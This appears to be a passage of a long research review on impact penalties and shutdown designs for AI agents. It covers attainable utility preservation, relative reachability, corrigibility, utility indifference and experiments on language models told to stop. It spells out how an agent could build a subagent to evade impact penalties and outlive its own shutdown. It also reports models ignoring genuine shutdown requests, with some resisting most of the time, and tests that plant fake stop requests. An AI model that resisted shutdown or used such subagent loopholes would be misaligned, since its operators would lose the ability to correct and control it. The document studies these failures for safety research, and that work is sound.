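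The inequality is an overestimate, as an upper limit must be, but it compares two rewards for one agent, so it does not bound what the agent and a subagent could do together. Turner's argument about subagents concerns the agent's motive for building one. In Armstrong's example, the penalty tracked the red button and the agent wanted the blue one, so the subagent could press the blue button without affecting the measurement. If the penalty tracks the blue button, whatever the subagent achieves there counts towards the agent's attainable value. To keep this value at the baseline, the subagent would have to withhold the reward that made it worth building.

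Turner allowed one exception, that an agent might build a subagent to smooth out small fluctuations in its attainable value, each of which would otherwise be penalized. He thought the agent would have easier ways to do that.

### The off-switch test

Turner checked the revised penalty in a small grid world called Correction. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends before it can get there unless it disables an off-switch within the first two turns. The best behaviour is therefore to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

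The simplest version of the original penalty handles this badly. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for each turn the agent is on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and pausing first is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next turn. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. The agent disables the switch whenever λ is at most 1. That threshold comes mainly from the penalty for reaching the goal, which ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary ability to zero. This incurs a penalty of λ and leaves a net reward of about 1 − λ.

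With the revised penalty, the agent disables the switch only when λ is at most 0.125, so it accepts shutdown over a much wider range of weights. The penalty now applies to the agent's progress towards the goal instead of to reaching it.

However, an agent that did nothing would also pass this test, and the penalty can produce such an agent. Suppose a task takes six moves and gives a reward of 1 on the last, with a discount factor close to 1. Each of the first five moves brings the agent closer to the reward, and pausing would forgo that gain, so each move incurs a penalty of about λ, however small the gain is. The last move has no penalty because there is no further reward to gain. The penalties total about 5λ, so the agent completes the task by the fastest route if λ is below about one fifth, and otherwise stays where it is.

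Krakovna objected similarly that the penalty would probably produce either an idle agent or one that simply maximised its reward, depending on how heavily it was weighted. She proposed a test with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. A good penalty should be able to produce the first outcome. Turner also considered it an open question whether his formula would lead to mild plans in richer environments.

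Turner would choose λ by the lowering procedure that Naiff and Goel describe, which works if catastrophic plans carry much larger penalties than reasonable ones. Suppose a reasonable plan is worth 0.3 and has an impact of 1, while a catastrophic plan is worth 1 and has an impact of 10. The agent adopts the reasonable plan once λ falls below 0.3, but doesn't prefer the catastrophic one until λ falls below about 0.08. A designer who lowers λ in small steps can easily stop between these two values. The gap between them disappears if the agent can find a catastrophic plan with a penalty near zero.

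### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong described such a plan to Turner privately, building on a point from a commenter called Ofer. The plan exploits the comparison with a single idle turn, which all four revisions had kept.

Suppose the subagent takes N turns to build and building it is close to the best way to earn R. The agent begins by writing the subagent's program. If the agent finishes building on time, after N turns, the subagent holds the agent back for one turn and then starts earning R. If the agent finishes one turn late, the subagent starts earning R immediately. The subagent therefore starts on the same turn in both cases, so on any given turn the agent can expect the same reward whether it continues building or pauses. The revised formula penalises only the difference between those two expected rewards, which is zero.

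In the blue-button world, building the subagent takes 10 turns and its walk to the button takes 9. With the delay, the subagent reaches the button on turn 20 whether or not the agent pauses once during construction. The trick takes one extra turn and lowers the value of the reward from 0.14 to 0.12.

Once the subagent exists, the agent stays idle and, as with any penalty that uses the stepwise baseline, pays nothing more.

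Turner's rescaling complicates the construction stage. If pausing carries no penalty, the denominator is also zero, and his rule tells the agent to do nothing. The agent would then use up its spare turn and incur the full penalty for resuming work. But that penalty is only about λ per turn and stops when the subagent is finished, so a subagent that keeps earning reward for long enough would still be worth building.

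Turner's inequality still holds in this scenario but no longer gives any protection. The subagent may greatly increase the agent's attainable value, but it increases the value after a pause by the same amount. Using the agent's own reward closes the gap between the goal and the measurement, but the stepwise baseline lets the reference level rise with the agent's power. This failure is therefore poor evidence that upper limits are harder than lower ones, since the same baseline makes both fail.

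### What Turner conceded and what he disputed

Turner accepted that the revised formula did not solve the problem. He basically agreed with Armstrong that the underlying fault was the agent's ability to restrict its own options, and wondered whether some design would remove its incentive to do so. He also accepted that the failure of four revisions to fix the problem was weak evidence that it was hard.

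He did not accept that the approach was doomed. He argued that critics had called earlier problems with impact measures fatal, but those problems had turned out to be design choices that could be changed. He expected the same to be true of the definition of inaction. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, he had also objected that Armstrong was assuming the agent would benefit from building a subagent. Armstrong answered that building one only had to improve the combined total of reward and penalty. Since the penalty is meant to hold the agent back, taking a few turns to neutralise it should usually improve that total.

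At the end of his 2020 series, Turner gave an 85% chance that an agent that really did avoid gaining power would not cause a catastrophe, assuming his conjecture about power-seeking was true. He gave only a 25% chance that any simple formula for avoiding catastrophe existed.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also doubted the idea. He asked what it could mean to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without expanding capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah replied that this seemed clear only because Turner had named the forbidden actions. He added that the instruction left open whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or find a better source of steel. Turner thought these were good questions but still believed there was a real distinction to find.

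Krakovna's main concern was that the agent's ability to earn its own reward is a poor guide to what happens to people. Suppose an AI earns reward by designing viruses and accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The revised penalty would apply when the AI read biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not when it caused the pandemic. A penalty based on random auxiliary rewards could discourage some side effects, if it counted losses in the agent's ability to earn those rewards. Turner conceded that his revision was unsuitable for ordinary side effects. He defended it only for superhuman systems, where he expected the pursuit of power to be the main danger.

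Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reported that attainable utility preservation also worked in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve on a grid. It reduced side effects there with little extra computation and without hurting performance on the task. But he wrote that he had no approach that would reliably prevent an AI from seeking power.

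### If reward does not determine a system's goals

Turner has since rejected a premise of his own argument, that a reward function specifies what a trained system wants. He now considers this a serious misunderstanding of how AI works. In his later view, reward determines how strongly each training experience changes the system, but the trained system need not value reward or try to maximise it.

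This removes the main advantage of his first revision, which depended on the designer already knowing the agent's goal. If a system trained on R ends up pursuing something else, its ability to earn R is another stand-in for its power, with the same weakness as the red button. The inequality between plain and penalised reward still holds, but it compares two formulas and may have little to do with what the system is trying to do.

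Armstrong's case is also weaker for some trained systems. His agent builds a subagent because it searches every available plan for the highest total of reward minus penalty. A trained system that does not care about this total has no such reason to look for loopholes in it, although it may build other systems for reasons of its own. His theorem is unaffected, because it does not depend on what the agent or the subagent wants.

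The original exchange still fully applies to a system that explicitly calculates a penalised score for each action and picks the highest-scoring one. Some recent work uses the penalty this way.

### The penalty in recent systems

Recent researchers have mostly borrowed the comparison with a baseline without trying to limit power. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline with values that an agent estimates by imagining possible situations, but penalises only negative effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues, much as Krakovna does, that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and aims instead to prevent harm to those in the system's care.

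The fullest adaptation to language models comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They identify three obstacles to using the original formula, which are that the designer has to compute the best possible result for every auxiliary reward, has no principled way to set λ, and gets no guarantee about how often harm will occur. In their version, weaker models act as overseers and score each action that a stronger model proposes. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default action. After each step, the system adjusts the weight:

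new λ = old λ + η × (observed harm − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm above α makes the system more cautious, and harmless steps make it less cautious. Under the method's assumptions, the long-run average harm does not exceed α.

Overman and Bayati tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for problems such as harm and dishonesty. These are the averages over ten runs of one game:

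| Setting | Rate of violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% without reducing reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about 25%. In a separate coding test, weaker overseers also limited how often a stronger model got deliberate sabotage past them, but the system solved fewer tasks as a result.

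These scores measure what overseers think of an action, not what the agent could attain, so Armstrong's theorem does not apply to them directly. But the method has a similar weakness. If a harmful action is worth at most 1 more to the agent than the default and the overseers' scores differ by 0.5, a weight of 2 is enough to block it. If the scores differ by only 0.01, the weight has to be 100. If the overseers see no difference, no weight is enough, and an agent that built a subagent carefully would design it to look that harmless.

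The guarantee also assumes that the default action never causes harm. That is reasonable for a choice in a text adventure, but an agent that has already started a dangerous subagent can cause harm by doing nothing. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate and learns from harm that has already happened.

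## The view that only losses should be penalised

Turner's revisions all assume that a designer needs an upper limit on power. Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, however, started from the worry that an agent might damage its surroundings while doing an ordinary job. A lower limit may be enough to prevent that, because most damage leaves fewer things possible afterwards. For example, nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. An agent that gains an ability and destroys nothing has done no damage in this sense, so there is nothing to penalise.

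This aim is modest, which its supporters see as an advantage. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarising the early experiments, concedes that guaranteeing that an agent learns the right goal may be hard, but suggests that keeping the right goal within reach may be easier.

### How relative reachability counts losses

Krakovna and colleagues track one ability for every possible state of the world, namely the ability to get there. The attainable value Vₓ(s) for reaching state x is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get from s to x, and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average fall in these values:

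penalty(s) = (1/N) × Σₓ max( 0, Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

N is the number of states and s′ is the baseline state. Rises count for nothing.

Their worked example is a room with two vases and an agent that can break either one. The room has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Without a discount factor, Vₓ is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for any other. The agent can reach all four states from the intact room. After breaking the first vase, it can reach only two, the present state and the one with both broken, so the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks the second vase as well, the penalty rises to 3/4.

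An older and cruder measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for the first broken vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability adds a penalty for each further vase, but the addition shrinks quickly because each broken vase halves the number of states still within reach. In a room full of vases, the eleventh adds less than 0.0005. A designer could avoid this by tracking broader goals, such as one for each vase being intact.

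A discount factor makes the penalty depend on how long a repair would take. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent breaks a vase. If mending it would take ten steps, the agent's ability to reach the intact room falls from 1 to 0.35, but if mending it would take one step, that ability falls only to 0.90. The more capable agent therefore gets a smaller penalty for the same breakage, even if it never mends the vase. Naiff and Goel warned that a lower limit protects less as power grows, and this is one way that can happen.

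The same room shows the problem with penalising gains. Suppose the first vase is on a conveyor belt and will break unless the agent lifts it off. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, it could reach two states. After lifting the vase off, it can reach four. Without a discount, the penalty on losses alone is 0, but the two-sided penalty is 1/2, the same as the penalty for breaking a vase that was safe.

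Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give a larger example in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. If an AI running a chemical plant found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, people would want it to go ahead, but a penalty on all impact would discourage it. They conclude that a designer has to specify which effects are good and which are bad. The designer still has to do this if only losses are penalised, because an average over all states gives a trivial option the same weight as a vital one. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful measure probably cannot ignore human preferences. She would include them in the features that describe a state or in the weights on different options.

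### A derivation from future tasks

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed intuitively right. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave it a foundation in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), arguing that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. On this view, a broken vase would not matter in a room that nobody would ever use again.

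They therefore give the agent its current task and one unknown future task, drawn at random from all the states it might have to reach. The agent earns extra reward if it can do the future task. On its own, that reward would make the agent meddle. If a person is about to eat some sushi, the agent has a reason to take the sushi away, in case a future task requires it.

To prevent this, the method compares the real agent with a hypothetical one that did nothing during the current task. If the real agent needs n steps to finish the future task and the idle one needs n′, the real agent's credit is γ raised to the larger of n and n′, because whichever finishes first has to wait for the other. Tasks that involve the sushi earn no credit, since the idle agent could not do them once the person had eaten it.

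The waiting rule makes the reward one-sided. Suppose the idle agent needs three steps. If the real agent needs five, its credit falls from 0.729 to 0.590, but if it needs two, its credit is still 0.729. In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. There, penalising only falls follows from caring about future tasks that would have been possible anyway, so it is more than a convenient choice of f. Krakovna and her co-authors also proved that in such a world an agent with no current task can do no better than stay idle. They could not extend the proof to worlds with chance events. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should let the vase fall when the visitor knocks it and leave it alone otherwise, but a comparison with the average outcome cannot distinguish these two cases.

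The 2020 paper also returned to the inaction baseline. Krakovna had earlier preferred the stepwise baseline, but it gives an agent no reason to close a door it has opened, even if the wind will later break something inside. A lower limit also still works when the agent has subagents under the inaction baseline, but not under the stepwise one. Krakovna is not satisfied with the inaction baseline either, because the longer an agent works, the less its world resembles the one in which it never started.

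### What each gridworld tested

Krakovna and colleagues compared one-sided and two-sided penalties in four gridworlds. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour each gridworld was built to reveal.

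For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. The agent never saw that score, and a designer outside a gridworld would not have it either. The successes are therefore best cases. The failures are more informative, because each one means that none of the eight weights worked.

The Sushi world tests whether an agent meddles. A belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off. Relative reachability scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, in which nobody had yet eaten the sushi, and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. One-sided and two-sided penalties did about equally well.

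In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. On both routes the agent ends up on the far side of the box and cannot restore the starting position, so this world tests whether a penalty distinguishes degrees of irreversibility. Unreachability scored 0, while relative reachability and attainable utility preservation scored close to 1 with every baseline.

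The one-sided penalty has an advantage in the Vase world, the conveyor belt where an agent can collect its reward for rescuing a vase and then put the vase back. Without a discount, relative reachability doesn't penalise the rescue, so the agent has no penalty to avoid by putting the vase back. The advantage disappears with a discount, because a rescued vase takes one more step to break. In the two-vase room with γ = 0.9, this adds a penalty of only 0.0475, but the agent incurs it on every turn until it puts the vase back.

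The fourth world is the off-switch test that Turner later used to check his revised penalty. The table gives the results for this world and the Vase world under the inaction baseline:

| Penalty | Change it covers | Did the agent leave the rescued vase alone? | Did it leave the off switch alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, no discount | Falls only | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, no discount | Any change | No | Yes |
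| Relative reachability, discounted | Falls only | No | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Any change | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Falls only | Sometimes | No |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Any change | No | Yes |

Every penalty that counted only decreases let the agent disable its off switch, while every penalty that counted any change prevented it. None of the six penalties passed both tests. Undiscounted unreachability did, but it is the measure that fails in the Box world.

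### Why the off switch gets no protection

If the agent in the off-switch world does nothing, its operators switch it off and it can no longer do anything, so its baseline abilities are zero. If it disables the switch, it keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so every difference from the baseline is an increase. A penalty on decreases alone is therefore zero, while a two-sided penalty counts the whole increase.

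Under the inaction baseline, the formula does not penalise the agent for disabling its off switch, and it also barely penalises damage the agent does after the moment when the operators would have switched it off. From that moment, the baseline abilities stay at or close to zero. No ability can fall below zero, so the agent can break every vase in the building almost without penalty.

Turner and colleagues found the same weakness in an ablation study, which changes one part of a design at a time. Their agents had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test, and so did a version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only falls. That version used the stepwise baseline, so the weakness does not come from comparing the agent with a world in which it never acted. The two-sided version passed with either inaction baseline.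 Turner and colleagues gave the same explanation, that an agent loses no ability by avoiding shutdown. They expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it used a two-sided penalty and the stepwise baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues reported the weakness in their own paper. They did not conclude that designers should always penalise gains, because this hinders changes that people want.

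The remedy that Krakovna later favoured for the Vase world makes the off-switch problem worse. She proposed rewarding the agent for every turn on which the vase is intact, so that it loses reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent keeps receiving reward after it finishes its task, which gives it a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. A penalty on losses does not offset that reason.

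Measuring losses relative to the starting state might avoid the weakness. The switch works at the start, so an agent that permanently disables it loses the option of a world with a working switch. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty with this baseline protected the switch, but Turner and colleagues found that their two-sided penalty with a starting-state baseline did so only at high weights. The baseline also brings back the meddling from the Sushi world. In a note to the AXRP interview, Krakovna warned that an agent with this incentive might try to control its environment to keep it stable and stop people from closing off options.

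### The dilemma and the evidence for it

A designer who accepts both Armstrong's theorem and the off-switch results must choose between two flawed penalties. A penalty on losses alone still works when there are subagents, but it does not protect the off switch. A two-sided penalty protected the switch in these tests, but only through its upper limit, which a subagent can mostly escape.

Suppose an agent under a two-sided penalty builds an independent subagent and then lets its operators switch the agent off on schedule. The agent's abilities drop to zero, just as they would have if it had done nothing. As long as the subagent leaves the tracked rewards at their baseline levels, there is no penalty, and the subagent continues the work without the machine that the operators could switch off. An agent could avoid Turner's later penalty, which applies only to increases, in the same way. Disabling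 an off switch takes an option away from the operators, which a measure of people's options could count, but relative reachability counts only the agent's options.

The first half of the dilemma holds in any setting, not only gridworlds, where an idle agent would be off and being off means having no abilities. A penalty on lost abilities cannot discourage such an agent from staying on. The second half has weaker support. Krakovna and colleagues note that the contrast between the two kinds of penalty does not appear in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode carries on. The protection from a two-sided penalty therefore seems to depend on how the designer represents shutdown. The experiments also never tested a two-sided penalty against a subagent, because no agent in these worlds could build anything. That part of the argument rests on Armstrong's theorem and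 his hand-worked examples.

Small worlds also produce accidental results. Unreachability passed the Sushi test only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did. In the first version of the Vase world, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. Krakovna stopped this by placing the vase where the agent could not catch up with it a second time, a fix she called a hack.

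Exact relative reachability is hard to calculate in larger worlds because it compares every pair of states, and a room with just 20 vases has more than a million states. The 2020 paper tried a neural network that estimates the values instead. In a puzzle with three boxes, an agent with no penalty caused three side effects per episode and one using the estimates caused about one, while the exact method ran out of memory. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that, in the Game of Life worlds, preserving only the agent's ability to earn a single random reward was enough. When Krakovna spoke to AXRP in 2021, nobody had yet run the basic test of whether a penalised agent would walk around the vases in a realistic room.

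## Whether shutdown designs show the same asymmetry

A penalty on lost abilities does not protect an off switch, so some researchers design for shutdown directly. Under such a design, the agent may still avoid being shut down, or it may shut itself down when nobody wants it to. If lower limits are easier to enforce than upper ones, unwanted self-shutdown should be the easier failure to prevent.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, which Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates. Three of them guard against the agent gaining independence from its operators, and two guard against it losing its function:

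| Requirement | Kind of limit |
|---|---|
| Shut down if someone presses the button | Upper, on independence |
| Have no incentive to prevent the press | Upper, on independence |
| Have no incentive to press the button or get someone else to press it | Lower, on function |
| Build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands | Upper, on independence |
| Otherwise do the normal task | Lower, on function |

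These requirements concern what the agent has reason to do, whereas Armstrong's theorem concerns what it is able to do. An agent that could easily break its switch may meet all five requirements, as long as it has nothing to gain by breaking it. So the theorem does not apply directly, and any asymmetry in shutdown designs needs a separate explanation.

For simple systems, designers can limit the ability instead. Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car with an emergency switch that nothing under the car's control can damage. This stops working once an agent can build or take over new machinery, and he thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection could do so.

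### The incentive explanation and its critics

The usual explanation for why upper limits are hard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that a few things, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of goals. More ability is usually one of them, so an agent tends to gain by exceeding an upper limit but seldom by falling below a lower one. If that is right, the designer has to defend an upper limit against an agent that is looking for ways around it, while the agent keeps to most lower limits because doing so serves its own goals.

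Armstrong's theorem follows from measuring only one of two active agents, and it holds whatever the agents want. The incentive explanation requires agents to have the right kind of goals, but it would apply even if the designer could measure perfectly.

Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in the paper that defined power. They shuffled the rewards among the states and compared positions across all the shuffles. If one position offers everything that another does, once the states are relabelled, it has at least as much power for most shuffles, and moving there tends to be the better choice. An agent that is off stays in a single state forever, so nearly any alternative offers more. For example, if a patient agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being off, and the rewards are random, being off is the best choice one time in ten.

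In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five objections to arguments of this kind. First, the theorems mostly show that agents would keep their options open, which is much weaker than showing that they would seek catastrophic levels of power. Money helps with most people's goals, yet few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. Second, the agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but the models of how they think are too simple even for human beings. Third, the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who choose rewards deliberately rather than at random. Fourth, some of the threats have simple technical fixes. Fifth, the agents lack any moral understanding or motivation, and nobody has shown that real systems would lack them to the same degree.

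He illustrates the point about simple fixes with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a designer puts in place of the single "off" state. The agent can move around Dreamland for ever but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available outside, and the theorem now implies that most agents would go in. In the ten-state example, replacing the "off" state with a Dreamland of 91 states would put the best choice in Dreamland 91 times in 100. If agents would behave like this, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if agents would recognise that Dreamland is much like being off, counting states was never a good guide to their behaviour.

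Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) applied similar reasoning to trained agents. An agent learns about the rewards in situations it meets during training, but training leaves open the rewards in new ones. Suppose that in a new situation one action leads to shutdown and another leads to a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the rewards of those two states turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that does not. If training is equally likely to produce either function, shutdown is the best choice at most half the time, and less often still when there are more states to return to.

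In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that every reward function consistent with training is equally likely. Trained systems learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

These objections seriously weaken the prediction of catastrophe, but the asymmetry needs only the much weaker claim that an agent with a task usually loses something by stopping before it finishes. This follows from having a task and doesn't require counting states. It doesn't hold for every task, however. Dreamland shows that a designer can reverse the incentive by changing what the agent gets when it is switched off. The incentive to resist shutdown therefore comes from the goals people tend to give agents, and it would not survive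 a different choice of goal.

### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved a theorem about why this is difficult, which Thorstad sets out in detail. The agent can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make one more likely.

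The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and it is indifferent to swapping one possible result for an equally good one with the same probability. It plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later. Finally, it cares about interfering with the button only because of what happens as a result.

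Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen without a press will try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers what would happen after a press will try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.1 if the agent interferes to prevent it, 0.5 if it does nothing and 0.9 if it interferes to cause it. For one agent, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 4. For another, the values are the other way round:

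| Action | Expected value if the agent prefers to continue | Expected value if the agent prefers to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the press | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Leave the button alone | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Cause the press | 4.6 | 9.4 |

The two columns are symmetrical. Both agents interfere with the button, and the theorem applies equally to the upper and lower limits. An agent's preferences determine which limit it breaks.

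Holtman produced the same pattern in a simulation. An agent runs a factory that makes petrol cars until the public presses a button to stop their production, and then makes electric cars. At any time the agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Each petrol car made before the press earns it a reward of 2. The agent lobbied for a later press when each electric car made after the press earned less than 2, for an earlier press when it earned more than 2, and not at all when it earned exactly 2.

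Some researchers have proposed deliberately using the opposite preference. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends building an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn its operators about what it could do. An agent with this goal would largely keep itself below the upper limit, but it would tend to fall below the lower one. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by making itself a threat. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

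Thorstad doubts that the proof describes an agent that people have asked to stop, though he does not dispute the proof itself. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to continue in general and still prefer to stop after a request. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that cares about human wishes will also care whether it obeyed, which contradicts Thornley's last assumption.

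This reply depends on the agent interpreting the request correctly. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses designs in which the agent learns what people want from their behavior, and so treats a request to stop as evidence of what they want. Such an agent may ignore instructions if people do not behave entirely rationally, or if it starts out with mistaken beliefs about them. It would then disobey in the cases where its operators most need to correct its mistakes.

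### What language models do when told to stop

If the incentive explanation is right, models in the middle of a task should sometimes resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested this, and Thorstad considers their assessment the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered more problems.

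The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

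Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the remaining resistance to shutdown in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. It was enough either to explain that the model should allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next task, or to give the reason for the shutdown, which was that the operators were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. That reason would have made an agent that valued its own survival more likely to resist, so the result suggests that the models were mainly trying to finish the task and had conflicting instructions about it.

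In a larger experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to shut down and recorded the model's response. The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations between developers and coding agents). With six kinds of request, ten cutoff points and seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The models could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or first check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature.

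The models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for SWE-chat and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified. Much of the variation was between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3% of tests on any of the three collections. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had almost finished, although a model's stated reason may not be its actual motive.

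In an earlier set of runs, the models had no way to check who was making a request. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working on Terminal-Bench tasks. In these cases the right response was to carry on, so the planted requests tested something close to the lower limit:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
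|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When models had no signature to check, those that obeyed genuine shutdown requests most reliably were mostly also the easiest to stop with a fake one. Gemini ignored only 4% of genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones, so its lower limit was much harder to keep than its upper one. DeepSeek did fairly well on both tests, so the trade-off is not strict. Six of the seven models ignored fewer genuine requests once they could check the signature, so part of the difficulty is that a model cannot otherwise tell who is asking.

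The planted test used only 32 requests per model, all with the same wording. Stopping for a fake request also shows too much obedience, which is different from wanting to stop. Biyani and colleagues tested only how models respond once a request has arrived, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals given in the conversation, and a model that acquired misaligned goals in training might resist more.

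These experiments give little support to a general asymmetry in how models treat their own shutdown. They don't show what happens to subagents, because the test blocks the commands a model proposes, so a model could not hand over its unfinished work before stopping.

### Why successors are different

Designers can remove an agent's interest in its shutdown button with a single adjustment. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A sufficiently intelligent AI would take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person. He proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

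In later versions with a shutdown button, the designer compensates the agent if someone presses the button. Suppose continuing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth nothing. The designer adds 10 to the reward for shutting down, so the agent expects 10 either way and gains nothing by preventing or causing the press. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* includes both conditions in its definition and adds that the agent should want to preserve the switch.

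The compensation does not achieve that last aim. Because a press does not change the agent's expected reward, the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Carey and Everitt point out that it therefore has no reason to maintain equipment it would use only during a shutdown, or to avoid building subagents that cannot be stopped.

Suppose the agent needs to build a helper for its task. The task is worth 10 if the helper ignores the shutdown button and 9 if the helper obeys it, because obeying requires extra equipment that reduces the value by 1. After compensation, the agent expects these same values whether or not someone presses the button, so it builds the helper that ignores the button. If someone then presses the button, the agent shuts down but the helper keeps working.

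Shutdown designs show the same asymmetry because of the agent's incentives. Its task gives it a reason to build subagents that work, but no reason to build ones that shut down when told to. If leaving out the shutdown mechanism saves even a little effort, the agent will leave it out. Compensation makes the agent indifferent to whether its own shutdown button is pressed, but still gives it no reason to build subagents that shut down.

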